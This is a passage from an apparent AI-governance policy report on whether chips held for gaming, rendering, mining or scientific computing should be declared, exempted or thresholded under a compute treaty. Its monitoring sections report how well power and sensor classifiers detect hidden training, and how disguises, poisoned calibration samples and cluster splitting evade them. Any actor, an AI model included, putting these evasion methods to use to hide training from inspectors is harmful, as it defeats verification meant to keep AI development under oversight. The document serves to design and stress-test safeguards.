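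| Rule | Limit in H100s | Training in 90 days | Would it cover the farm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, monitoring | 16 | 4 × 10²² FLOP | Yes |
| Miotti and colleagues, licence | about 100 | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | Yes, if gaming cards count |
| US remote-access rule, 2026 | 758 | 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No, even with Chinese customers |
| Aguirre, licence | about 1,000 | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No |
| US small-order allowance, 2025 | 1,700 | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No |
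| Baker and colleagues | 2,000 or more | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP or more | No |

The limits differ by a factor of more than 100, partly because they serve different purposes. Scher and colleagues want to stop general AI capabilities from advancing, so they need to find fairly small clusters. The US government wants to slow AI progress in particular countries while its own companies continue to sell chips, and can tolerate a good deal of uncounted computing power.

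If the company started training AI on its cards, their design, marketing, speed, location and number would stay the same. Rules based on those facts would apply as before, so rule-makers have to decide in advance whether such a farm is acceptable. Only a rule based on use would treat the farm differently, and that rule depends on the owner reporting the change or someone else noticing it.

The other tests are easier to check, but companies can plan around them. Nvidia chose both the RTX 4090's market and the exact speed of its Chinese version. The animation company could not easily change either, but it could divide its cards among 22 buildings with slow connections between them, so that each building stayed below both of the draft agreement's cluster limits. Scher and colleagues forbid splitting up clusters to stay under the limits. To enforce that ban, inspectors would again have to judge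 the owner's intentions, by asking why the company had moved its cards.

The 2026 remote-access rule covers some changes of use. Morrison Foerster explains that it can apply when chips exported for an acceptable purpose later give Chinese customers access above the threshold, even if the current holder had no part in the original sale. Paragraph 38 of the nuclear model agreement, on the return of exempted material to safeguards, works similarly. But the US licence requirement depends on what the exporter or the company transferring the chips knows, and a cloud provider may not know who ultimately owns its customer.

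## Can anyone confirm that a chip is not being used for AI, or make it unable to be?

Inspectors with a probe on a chip's power cable can probably tell AI training from rendering or mining, at least when they check chips one at a time. Nobody has shown that they could tell training from a large scientific simulation if the operator wanted to deceive them. Changing the chip is a safer basis for an exemption, but only if the change removes something training needs, such as memory or certain circuits.

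### What training looks like from outside

During training, chips repeatedly calculate how each weight should change, exchange results and update the weights. On a large cluster, each cycle takes about a second. Chips draw more power while calculating than while waiting for each other's results, so the whole building's power draw rises and falls with the cycle. On a single chip, the update causes a short dip in power because updating depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic.

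*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a 2025 paper, lists quantities a chip could meter. It links heavy traffic between chips to jobs spread over many chips, whether training or inference. Traffic between a chip and the rest of its computer can come from saving copies of a model or loading batches of data. Energy and clock cycles indicate only how hard the chip is working, and rendering can keep a chip as busy as training. Performance counters give more detail by recording how often a program uses particular circuits.

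Job records show who ran a program, on which chips and for how long. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), cloud companies can already use billing data to notice when a customer rents many chips on a fast network, a possible sign of large-scale training. They could also ask customers to declare their work and check the declarations against the billing data. These records are less useful when the suspect owns the computer and writes the logs. Inspectors can then look at the cabling and question the staff. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include on-site inspectors.

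### How well can software classify a chip's work?

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took readings once a second from the built-in sensors of nine Nvidia chip models, ranging from a laptop chip to the B200, while the chips ran various jobs. The readings included power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. Of the 1,404 runs, 867 were training and 352 were inference. The rest included 65 runs of scientific computing, 36 of cryptocurrency mining and 36 of rendering or video processing.

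Their classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, correctly classified 98.2 per cent of half-minute samples. It missed about 1 per cent of the training samples and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the others. Each card produces 2,880 samples a day, so at that rate a rendering farm with 1,000 cards and no AI training would set off about 88,000 false alarms daily. Inspectors would have to ignore single alarms and look for cards flagged for hours. That works if the errors are scattered, but not if one kind of rendering job consistently resembles training.

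Rahman and Tajdari also tried to fool their classifier with 20 kinds of disguise. Some made training resemble mining or a fast Fourier transform, a calculation common in science. In the group containing these disguises, the classifier caught 80 to 100 per cent of each kind it had not seen before. It did worst against disguises built with knowledge of its inner workings, catching 43 to 87 per cent. It caught at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training that used several processors, which matters more for large models. But an owner who controls the software could report false sensor readings, so the method needs chips with tamper-resistant sensors.

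An external probe avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped one around the power cables of a single H200 and made five-second recordings covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. One of the non-AI tasks was an idle chip. Most were single operations in a loop, such as sorting or multiplying matrices, whereas a real simulation or rendering program combines many such operations.

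Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises, which slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. They tested the classifier on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99 per cent of training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 per cent under the fourth, which hid small updates in a stream of inference. An extra rule that looked for the power dip raised that figure to at least 98 per cent. All four disguises imitated inference. Gargiulo and Kulp did not test training disguised as rendering or scientific computing, which someone claiming an exemption for those uses would want to imitate.

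### Checking against recordings of permitted work

Inspectors could instead record a chip's supply current during its declared work, then look for anything different. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 whose declared work was inference and idling. The monitor was built using only recordings of that work, yet it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second samples of training, including training under five kinds of disguise. In continuous use it detected all 188 hidden training episodes, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

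Inspectors would record a rendering studio's usual jobs. The recordings would have to be complete, because the monitor flags any activity missing from them. When Kimpson left out idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle. A gap like this makes the monitor useless, but inspectors would notice the problem.

A more serious problem is that the owner could secretly train a model while the inspectors are recording. Kimpson set the alarm level with 340 samples of permitted work. Adding 18 samples of training to them made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training, and it raised no false alarms that might have warned the inspectors. Studios and laboratories change their programs often, so they would regularly need new recordings, and each would be another opportunity to cheat.

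### Why simulation is the hard case

A weather simulation divides the atmosphere into blocks and assigns some to each chip. The chips calculate the next few minutes of weather, exchange values at the edges of their blocks and repeat. A large simulation can use thousands of linked accelerators for weeks and regularly save its state. Long running times, heavy traffic between chips and power use that rises and falls regularly are also the main outward signs of AI training.

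Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for that cycle with a single meter for a whole building. Their method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs in five-minute recordings and raised false alarms in 1 per cent of recordings without a main training run. The most effective disguise, varying the amount of work between updates, hid training in up to 73 per cent of recordings, but a full day of monitoring still caught 87 per cent of the runs. In small experiments, this kind of disguise required 93 to 267 per cent more computing to train an equally good model.

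These figures come from a mathematical model of a data centre whose permitted work was mainly inference. Kimpson and colleagues point out that the meter detects a regular schedule rather than training itself, so a non-AI program with a similar cycle would also set off an alarm. The false-alarm rate at a weather centre could therefore be much higher than 1 per cent.

Simulations also differ from each other. *Minos* (2026), a study of jobs on scientific clusters, reports that an earlier method of sorting programs by power and performance could not handle the complicated power spikes of modern programs. With no typical simulation to compare against, inspectors would probably need recordings of each important program.

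The number format may be the best clue to whether a chip is being used for AI. Many simulations need 64-bit arithmetic, while training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer, and performance counters can show which circuits a chip is using. But some newer scientific software builds 64-bit results out of many 8-bit operations, which run on the same circuits as AI. Other simulations contain neural networks that researchers retrain as they go. Flagging these as AI training would be correct, and whether they are allowed would depend on the agreement.

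| Study | Measurement | Non-AI work tested | Disguises tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Sensors in nine models of chip | Science, mining, rendering, idle | 20 kinds, some imitating science or mining |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one H200 | 25 simple tasks | Four, all imitating inference |
| Kimpson | Probe on one H200 | Idle only, as permitted work | Five |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated meter for a building | None as permitted work | Eight |

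None of the four studies measured a simulation running across hundreds of accelerators.

### Checking the work itself

Inspectors have alternatives to outside measurements. Baker and colleagues list several options for non-AI work in AI data centres. The owner could move the job to ordinary processors, or do it with a neural network so that the checks for AI work apply. Inspectors could examine the code, watch the work openly if it is not secret, or develop a way to verify the job's results.

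Such a test would be fairly easy for rendering. Inspectors could choose a few frames at random, render them again on a computer they trust, and compare the pictures and the time taken. If a frame that supposedly took ten hours takes two, the studio would have to account for the other eight. Mining is easier still to check, because its puzzles are designed so that anyone can verify an answer quickly. The records of a mining pool, which shares rewards among its members, show roughly how many attempts each member made.

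Inspectors could check a simulation by rerunning the program from one saved state to see whether it reaches the next. They would have to keep the test short, because chips working in parallel may add numbers in a different order, and in a weather model the resulting tiny differences soon grow. They would also need the program. A university might share its climate model, but the United States would not let foreign inspectors run the nuclear weapons codes on El Capitan.

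After checking enough jobs, inspectors could add up the chip-hours those jobs required and see how many remain unexplained. A power meter cannot replace this work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculate in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that, in the worst case, a meter could not rule out hidden computing greater than an A100's entire declared capacity.

Scher and Thiergart think it is difficult to tell what kind of work chips are doing from power use and similar measurements when a government is trying to cheat. They think it could become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code. Such access may be acceptable at a national laboratory, but no comparable check is practical for a gaming card in someone's home.

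### Nvidia's mining limits

The best-known attempt to block one use of a general-purpose chip was Nvidia's limit on Ethereum mining. In early 2021, miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers struggled to find any. That February, Nvidia launched the RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved the mining speed. In May, it added the limiter to new versions of several faster cards. Miners had completely defeated the limiter by May 2022.

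A similar limit on AI would be harder to design. Ethereum miners all ran the same calculation, which no game needed and which used memory in an unusual pattern. AI training programs vary much more and consist largely of matrix multiplications, which many games now use to sharpen images and generate extra frames. Slowing all matrix multiplications would make the card worse for games, so the card would have to detect training reliably and slow only that, even though its owner controls the computer.

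Another weakness of software limits is that once someone has defeated one, other owners can copy the method with almost no effort. By contrast, someone who wants the uranium from a thousand shields has to melt every one of them.

Nvidia also introduced the CMP series of mining-only cards in 2021. The fastest, the CMP 170HX, used the same chip design as the A100 accelerator. Nvidia gave it only 8 GB of memory, compared with 40 or 80 GB on an A100, and about a thirtieth of the A100's connection speed to the rest of the computer. These limits hardly affected mining. A manufacturer can therefore make the same silicon good at one job and poor at another by changing what surrounds it.

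Mining-only cards brought Nvidia about $550 million in the year to January 2022, compared with $12.5 billion from gaming products. One drawback for miners was that these cards were hard to resell. A miner who quit could sell a gaming card to a gamer, but few people wanted a card with no display socket. Any product deliberately made useless for AI would also be harder to resell, so buyers might expect a lower price or an exemption in return.

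Nvidia has also limited the AI performance of some gaming cards, which encourages AI companies to buy its more expensive accelerators. IAPS notes that Nvidia's incentive to do this could reverse if gaming cards became the only chips it could sell to Chinese AI companies.

In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) suggest that governments could define gaming chips by design features that inherently limit AI performance. They found that such features and rated speed together could predict a chip's performance far more precisely than rated speed alone. But they studied chips running language models, and a design that runs them slowly may not be equally slow at training.

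### Limiting how many chips can work together

Large training runs need many chips, so a rule could restrict a chip's connections to other chips without limiting its speed. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND explored this idea in a January 2024 report on technical changes that might justify exempting chips from US export controls. In their "fixed set" design, chips could form a small group but could not join a much larger cluster.

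Scher and Thiergart develop the idea further with an example in which 128 chips have fast links to each other but a very slow connection to anything else. That slow connection can carry the text going in and out of a finished model, but not the much larger updates that groups of chips exchange in ordinary training. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the code.

A group of that size can still train a model. At 35 per cent utilisation, 128 H100s could do about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP in 90 days and would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in less than nine months. Scher and colleagues would ban new training at that threshold. Link limits are therefore better suited to agreements with higher training thresholds.

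Better methods of distributed training could also weaken the limits. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* supports the approach with simple experiments but identifies such methods as the main threat to it. A limit based on the traffic of ordinary training would have been far too loose to stop the Covenant-72B run, whose participants exchanged updates only about every 20 minutes.

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* aims, more modestly, to make it uneconomic to train a new frontier model across such groups. Under this design, inspectors would open the machines at least once to look for undeclared network parts, especially wireless ones. They would then rely on cameras, special enclosures and random inspections.

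The link-speed limit in US export rules was too generous to keep chips from being used to train AI models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that BIS dropped the limit in 2023 because it believed chips below it could train models nearly as well as chips above it. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, whose links ran at 400 GB per second instead of the H100's 900. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* adds that manufacturers could understate a chip's link speed or make it adjustable after sale. A connection meant only for text would be thousands of times slower than the H800's links.

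Link limits would barely affect mining, which needs almost no communication. They would have little effect on rendering because each frame is a separate job, although the chips would still have to load large scene files. But a limit that stopped 10,000 chips from training one model would also stop them from running a single atmospheric simulation, so link limits could not justify an exemption for the largest scientific computers.

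### Are inference chips unable to train?

Some chips sold mainly for running finished models (inference) can also train new ones. Nvidia's L4, for example, is popular for inference but also runs ordinary training software. Calculating how to adjust a model's weights during training takes the same kind of matrix multiplication as running the model. Scher and Thiergart list inference-only chips among the technologies that still need development, which implies that today's inference chips are not limited enough to rule out training.

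Google's first tensor processing unit, which it began using in 2015, came closer to being an inference-only chip. It was designed for 8-bit whole numbers, which were too coarse for normal training, and Google gave the next version a more suitable number format so that it could train models. Developers have since learned to do much of their training in 8-bit formats, so limiting a chip to low precision is now a weaker safeguard against training.

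### What would count as a non-AI end-use form?

Under the Additional Protocol, a state can stop declaring uranium exempted for non-nuclear use once it is in a finished non-nuclear product, such as a shield. An equivalent rule for chips could apply when converting a product to AI training would cost more or take longer than obtaining suitable chips another way. Which products qualify would depend on the chip market. If an agreement made accelerators scarce, more expensive conversions would become worthwhile, as they did for the Chinese workshops that rebuilt RTX 4090s.

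The table gives rough estimates for four products, with the CMP 170HX as the card with restricted links.

| Product | Main obstacle to training | Time to convert | Cost to convert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home graphics card | None for a small model | Minutes for one card; weeks for a cluster | Nothing for one card; perhaps $1,000 to $2,000 per card for servers and networking |
| Games console | The maker's software lock; limited memory | Weeks with the maker's help; otherwise unpredictable | Low per console, but a large run needs thousands |
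| Card with restricted links | Little memory; slow connection | Minutes for a very small model; months if the hardware needs rebuilding | Possibly more than the card is worth |
| Bitcoin mining chip | No suitable circuits or memory | Conversion is impossible | The price of a different chip |

By this standard, a home graphics card is not in a non-AI end-use form. Its owner can train a small model on it the day they install the software, and the main barrier to larger runs is collecting many cards and linking them.

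A console is a better candidate, but its most important barrier is a lock that the maker controls. Sony's withdrawal of Linux from the PlayStation 3 showed that a company can remotely change what millions of consoles can do. A government with influence over the maker might gain the same power. The hardware also offers some protection, because a PlayStation 5 has about a fiftieth of an H100's 16-bit speed. It would take some 18,000 of them to do 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, even at 35 per cent utilisation.

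The strength of a restriction on a card's links depends largely on how the manufacturer imposes it. A software setting has the same weakness as Nvidia's mining limits, but if the connections or memory are physically missing, someone has to alter every card to restore them. The CMP 170HX has 8 GB of memory, which at 16 bytes per weight can hold a model with only half a billion weights during ordinary training, and its slow connection makes it hard to split a larger model among several cards.

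Of the four, only the Bitcoin chip clearly passes. It is closer to practicably irrecoverable uranium, on which safeguards can end, than to a shield that is only exempt from them.

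## Should chips held for non-AI purposes be declared, exempted or subject to a threshold?

An agreement could safely leave out Bitcoin machines, because they cannot train AI models. It would still need a rule for gaming cards, render farms and scientific computers. There are four main candidates:

- universal declaration, under which everyone who owns an AI-capable chip reports it
- exemption by type, under which owners of certain products, such as gaming cards, report nothing
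- a size threshold, under which owners report only clusters above a certain size
- the nuclear pattern, under which owners can ask for an exemption but the state still declares the exempted chips

Researchers have suggested both exemption by type and a size threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, would cover only accelerators, while Scher and colleagues set a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents and Baker and colleagues set one at thousands of chips. None of them supports universal declaration, which is useful mainly as an extreme case. The nuclear pattern is an analogy with the IAEA's rules, not a published proposal.

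If chip rules followed the nuclear model, an animation company would apply through a national authority to have its graphics cards released from routine monitoring, giving their number, model, location and use. All exemptions in the country would count towards one cap. This is stricter than the IAEA's model agreement, which caps exemptions based on quantity but not those based on use. The state would still declare the cards every year, with a code for AI use, non-AI use or no settled use. The exemption would end if the company stored the cards with declared AI chips or connected them to such chips.

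### One state with four holdings

An imaginary state, Arcadia, has 2 million high-end gaming cards in homes and a public supercomputer with 10,000 accelerators. It also has an animation company with 600 gaming cards and another company's former Ethereum-mining hall with 5,000. The table treats 100 gaming cards as 33 H100s, the ratio from Baker and colleagues, and each of the supercomputer's accelerators as one H100. The last column gives the time needed for 10²⁴ FLOP, the strictest draft's limit on new training, assuming 35 per cent utilisation and a good network in each building.

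| Holding | Chips | H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes | 2,000,000 | 660,000 | Not practical while scattered |
| Supercomputer | 10,000 | 10,000 | 3 days |
| Former mining hall | 5,000 | 1,650 | 20 days |
| Render farm | 600 | 198 | 5½ months |

Homes hold 98 per cent of Arcadia's computing power. If the government's count of home cards were wrong by 2 per cent, the error would be 13,200 H100-equivalents, more than the other three holdings combined. All the gaming cards count for about half as much when measured in the 16-bit format common in training, but homes still hold most of the computing power.

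The cards in homes matter mainly because someone could collect them. One per cent of them, installed in one building with a fast network, would equal 6,600 H100s and could do about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days.

### What would be on the register?

Universal declaration would in theory cover every chip, but it would require about 2 million forms. Even at five minutes each, households would spend about 167,000 hours a year on them. People would also have to report when they sold a card, gave it away or threw it out.

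Many households would not bother to declare their chips. Martinez reported in *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use* (2026) that fewer than a third of data-centre companies responded when the state's utility regulator asked about their water and electricity use. The regulator heard from 28 companies with 92 facilities, and one legislator called the result "Bad data, bad study." If Arcadia's households responded at the same rate, its register would be missing more than 440,000 H100-equivalents.

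If gaming cards were exempt by type, only the supercomputer centre would have to report. The mining hall would be exempt even though it could complete, in under three weeks, a training run that the strictest draft bans. If Arcadia had built its supercomputer entirely from CPUs, as China did with LineShine, a register of accelerators would be empty.

A threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would cover the supercomputer, the hall and the render farm. A threshold of 2,000 would cover only the supercomputer. The hall has 1,650 H100-equivalents and could do about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, which is less than half of a 10²⁵ FLOP training limit but more than four times a 10²⁴ limit. Arcadia's best threshold therefore depends on how much training the agreement allows.

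Filling in the form would be a small part of the burden on the animation company. Scher and colleagues would prohibit clusters above 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, and they expect inspectors to need continuing physical access at first. The company would have to admit inspectors or move its chips to a monitored facility, even though it has never trained a model.

A rule that followed the nuclear pattern could use the same 16-H100 threshold and cover the same three sites, but it would treat them differently. The animation company could apply for an exemption because it uses its cards to make films. The owner of the former mining hall could not, because the cards have had no settled use since mining stopped. The supercomputer would not qualify either if it spent part of the year training AI models.

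| Rule | H100-equivalents on the register | Left out | Owners who report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal declaration | 671,848 if everyone responds | Cards that people fail to report | About 2 million |
| Exemption of gaming cards | 10,000 | 661,848 | 1 |
| Threshold of 16 | 11,848 | 660,000 | 3 |
| Threshold of 2,000 | 10,000 | 661,848 | 1 |
| Nuclear pattern | 11,848, plus a rough national figure for homes | Individual home cards | 3 |

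Including a rough figure for chips in homes departs slightly from the nuclear rules, which leave the smallest holdings of uranium out of the national total. Arcadia could estimate this figure from sales without asking any household.

### How large could the exemption be?

The IAEA's exemption limits are strictest for the material closest to use in a weapon. For plutonium, the limit is an eighth of a significant quantity. Chips need little conversion before they can train a model, so they resemble plutonium more than natural uranium.

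The closest equivalent to a significant quantity of nuclear material would be the number of H100s that could complete a banned training run in a set time. In the table, that time is 90 days, utilisation is 35 per cent, and the cap is an eighth of the resulting number of H100s.

| Training banned above | H100s needed | Cap on exemptions | What Arcadia could exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 370 | 46 | None of the three sites |
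| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,700 | 460 | The render farm |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 370,000 | 46,000 | All three sites, if small quantity alone is enough |

Under the strictest limit, the nuclear pattern would give the animation company no relief, because its 198 H100-equivalents are more than four times the cap. None of these caps is large enough to cover the home cards, and even a cap of 370,000, the full amount for the loosest limit, would cover little more than half of them. An agreement that followed the nuclear pattern would therefore have to exclude small holdings before applying the cap.

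The exemption would have to end whenever the cards' use changed, including when the animation company sold them or closed, and not only when they joined declared chips. The company could train a model on its own 600 cards without connecting them to anything else. Inspectors would need a way to detect a change of use, such as re-rendering sample frames.

### The American survey of cryptocurrency miners

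In 2024 the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Department of Energy, tried to require cryptocurrency miners to report how much electricity they consumed. The requirement applied to computer owners because of what they used their machines for.

The U.S. Energy Information Administration had already searched company accounts, trade publications and news articles. It identified 137 mining sites but could estimate the maximum power use of only 101, according to its *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024). Miners are difficult to find because their operations range from a single workstation to 100,000 machines, and because they move to places with cheaper electricity, often with the machines stacked in containers.

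On 24 January 2024, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) asked the White House budget office for emergency permission to survey 82 cryptocurrency mining companies every month. EIA's request, *Cryptocurrency Mining Facilities* (2024), said the survey was urgent because Bitcoin's price had risen by about half in three months, which encouraged mining, and a cold snap was straining the electricity grid. The budget office approved the request two days later.

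The reports would have taken little time. EIA (2024) estimated 492 hours a year for all 82 companies, at a cost of $42,981, or six hours and about $520 for each company.

The Texas Blockchain Council, a trade association, and Riot Platforms, a Bitcoin miner, sued on 22 February. They argued that the agency had rushed the survey, not asked for public comment and failed to protect companies' proprietary data, according to E&E News' *Crypto industry sues EIA over analysis of energy use*. The next day a judge temporarily stopped the agency from collecting the data. In a settlement on 1 March, the agency agreed to destroy the answers it had received and to go through the normal public notice and comment process if it tried again, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *To end a lawsuit Department of Energy agrees to halt its survey* (2024).

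The case ended before any court decided whether the government could demand this information, so it is mainly evidence about procedure. But it suggests that a short form can provoke strong opposition, since six hours of paperwork a year was probably not the companies' main concern.

Miners also objected to being singled out. Inside Climate News' *US Government Launches New Attempt to Gather Data on Electricity Usage* reports that, at a public meeting about a new survey later in 2024, industry representatives asked the agency to cover all data centres. Owners of AI-capable chips might likewise object to a special register for miners or gamers. A threshold that applied to every large cluster would avoid that complaint.

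### Counting data centres by size

The agency's next attempt covered data centres in general. In March 2026 it started voluntary trials in Texas, Washington State and the area around Washington, DC, where it had identified 196 companies (EIA, 2026). In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren that April, it defined a data centre as a building, or a distinct part of one, that mainly houses servers and related equipment (EIA, 2026). The definition does not depend on what the servers compute.

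On 27 November the agency proposed an annual survey of every data centre designed for at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment. It expects 1,400 responses, each taking nearly nine hours, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The public can comment until 26 January 2027. The notice does not state whether companies would have to respond, although the agency's administrator told Warren in April that it planned a mandatory survey.

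Since 2023, the European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive has required data centres with a power demand above 500 kilowatts to report publicly, according to the European Commission. *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the European data-centre industry association (EUDCA), explains that member states may lower this threshold but not raise it.

Both power thresholds would cover Arcadia's supercomputer and its mining hall. An RTX 4090 draws up to 450 watts, so 5,000 of them draw up to about 2.3 megawatts. The render farm's 600 cards draw only 0.27 megawatts and would probably fall below both thresholds. Koopmanschap and Barten allow about 1 kilowatt for each H100 with its supporting equipment. By that measure, the EU threshold equals about 500 H100s and the American one about 1,000, respectively about 30 and 60 times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose.

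These surveys measure energy, so they are an imperfect model for a chip register. A hall of Bitcoin machines and a hall of AI accelerators could draw the same number of megawatts. A list based on energy use would give inspectors addresses to check, but the inspectors would still have to find out which chips were inside.

The EU rules also exempt data centres that serve only defence or civil protection from reporting. The exemption has no cap, and the exempted sites do not appear in the European database under another heading. If an AI agreement copied this exemption, a government could put any number of accelerators in a military data centre without declaring them. The condition that a site serve "exclusively" the exempted purposes is more useful. Applied to scientific computing, it would stop a centre that sometimes trained AI models from claiming exemption for the whole machine.

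The first round of EU reporting produced poor data because many operators lacked sufficient or accurate figures, according to Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data*. The Commission still plans to use the database, and in July 2026 it published a revised draft of a mandatory rating scheme for data centres, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres*. A chip register would be easier to start in one way, because operators can count processors from invoices or by walking through the building, while measuring energy and water can require new meters.

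### Could sales records replace reports by owners?

American regulators are starting to get information about large computer sites from the companies that supply them. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has approved a plan under which electricity utilities would report customers that use 50 megawatts or more, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news article. Under an agreement, chip makers and distributors could similarly be asked for their sales records.

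Sales and other public records already show a good deal about who owns AI accelerators. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Locating the chips was much harder, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers sites that hold only 15 per cent of the total.

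Gaming cards are resold more often, but the firms that build them know which distributors buy them. A government could combine these firms' sales figures with customs records to estimate how many cards had entered the country. It would then have to guess how many had broken, gone abroad or gone out of use.

An estimate of this kind could replace reports from households, but it could not show that someone had collected cards for training. Arcadia's mining hall holds 5,000 cards, which is 0.25 per cent of the number in homes. If someone moved that many cards from homes into a warehouse, the change would be far too small to see in a national estimate.

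Distributors could also report bulk orders. If they had to report any order of more than 48 cards, just below 16 H100-equivalents, the government would probably have learned of the animation company when it bought its equipment. But a buyer could avoid attention by using many shops or buying second-hand, and the owner of the mining hall may have bought the cards years before any agreement existed. A sales record also shows at most the use the buyer intended at the time. The government would therefore still need reports from the owners of the farm and the hall.

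### Privacy, paperwork and secrecy

Unlike the other three rules, a universal register would require a list of gamers, with the addresses of 2 million households that own expensive electronics. Burglars could use the list to choose targets if it leaked, and governments could use it for other purposes. Baker and colleagues keep their scope narrow partly to limit such abuse.

A size threshold would still leave one privacy problem. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a thousand volunteers who trained a model together from home could count as one cluster. Enforcing this by monitoring home internet connections would be very intrusive. Drafters could instead make the organiser responsible, since the organiser has to distribute the work and knows roughly how many chips are taking part. This would work less well if the organiser were anonymous or lived in a country outside the agreement.

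The amount of paperwork depends heavily on the threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, while 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. A threshold of 16 H100s would bring in still more sites, including studios and university departments that are not usually considered data centres. Most organisations could tolerate nine hours of reporting a year, which is how long the American agency expects its survey to take. Inspections would be a much greater burden, so it would make sense to require reports from many more sites than inspectors visit.

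Companies have reason to keep their chip numbers secret, because a rival could use the numbers to judge how much work a studio can take on or how fast a laboratory is growing. The EU's reporting scheme has already raised problems of confidentiality and commercial sensitivity, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label*.

European and American officials have answered this objection similarly. According to the Green Web Foundation, which campaigns for a greener internet, EU operators must send their data to the Commission through their national government even if they do not publish it, and the Commission planned to release aggregated figures. The proposed American survey would also publish only aggregates. This works well in a country with hundreds of sites, but Arcadia has one render farm, one mining hall and one supercomputer, so a total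 for each category would reveal every owner's holdings.

Aggregate figures would not be enough for an international agreement, because inspectors need to know what is at a particular address before they can check it. Some inspectors may come from a rival country, though the agreement could keep the declarations confidential, as the IAEA does.

### Ageing limits, split holdings and hidden sites

A threshold in H100-equivalents covers owners of fewer chips as chips improve. If gaming cards keep getting 27 per cent faster with each generation, the number needed to exceed 16 H100-equivalents would fall from 49 to 31 after two more generations, and more small studios would have to report.

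A power threshold becomes looser as chips become more efficient. One megawatt runs about 1,430 H100s, counting only the chips' own consumption. It runs 1,000 of the newer B200s, which together do as much computing as about 2,300 H100s. An energy survey could therefore miss more computing power each year even if its rules stay the same.

Regular reviews would help with both problems, though the procedure could favour one side. In the EU, for example, governments can only tighten the threshold. If better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a dangerous model, an AI agreement would need an easy way to lower its threshold, and smaller owners would need some warning before it applied to them.

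Owners could also stay below a threshold by dividing their chips. The company with the mining hall could spread its 5,000 cards over about 105 sites with no more than 48 cards each. According to 商傳媒, the proposed American survey treats a campus with shared power and cooling as one facility. If the agreement did the same, the company could not split its cards between neighbouring buildings on such a campus to stay below the threshold. Scattered cards would be much less useful for training, but the company could reunite them when it needed them.

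A national total, like the one for smaller holdings of unrefined uranium, could partly solve this problem. With the same proportions, the government would add up all holdings between 1.6 and 16 H100-equivalents, or roughly 5 to 48 gaming cards. Arcadia's total would then include the 105 sites. To avoid that, the company would need 1,250 sites with four cards each. But the government would also have to estimate how many cards were in internet cafés and small design firms.

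None of these rules would reveal a site that its owner left off the register. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, if nobody tries to hide them. They base this figure on a study in which a classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s needs cooling equipment much like a hospital's or supermarket's, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Arcadia's supercomputer would be close to the smallest size that satellites can find, and its mining hall and render farm would be well below it.

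A register that looks complete could therefore give other countries too much confidence. Baker and colleagues treat the search for undeclared chips, including large decentralised collections, as a separate task from checking declared ones. For the search, they suggest whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

A duty to declare chips makes informants' reports more useful. Suppose an electrician reports that 5,000 graphics cards are running in an unlisted hall in Arcadia. If the agreement required owners to declare holdings above 16 H100-equivalents, or to declare even exempted chips, as the nuclear rules do for exempted material, the missing entry would be a violation. Inspectors could then act without first proving that anyone had trained a model. If the agreement exempted gaming cards by type, the owner would not have to declare them, and inspectors would need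 evidence of the training itself.
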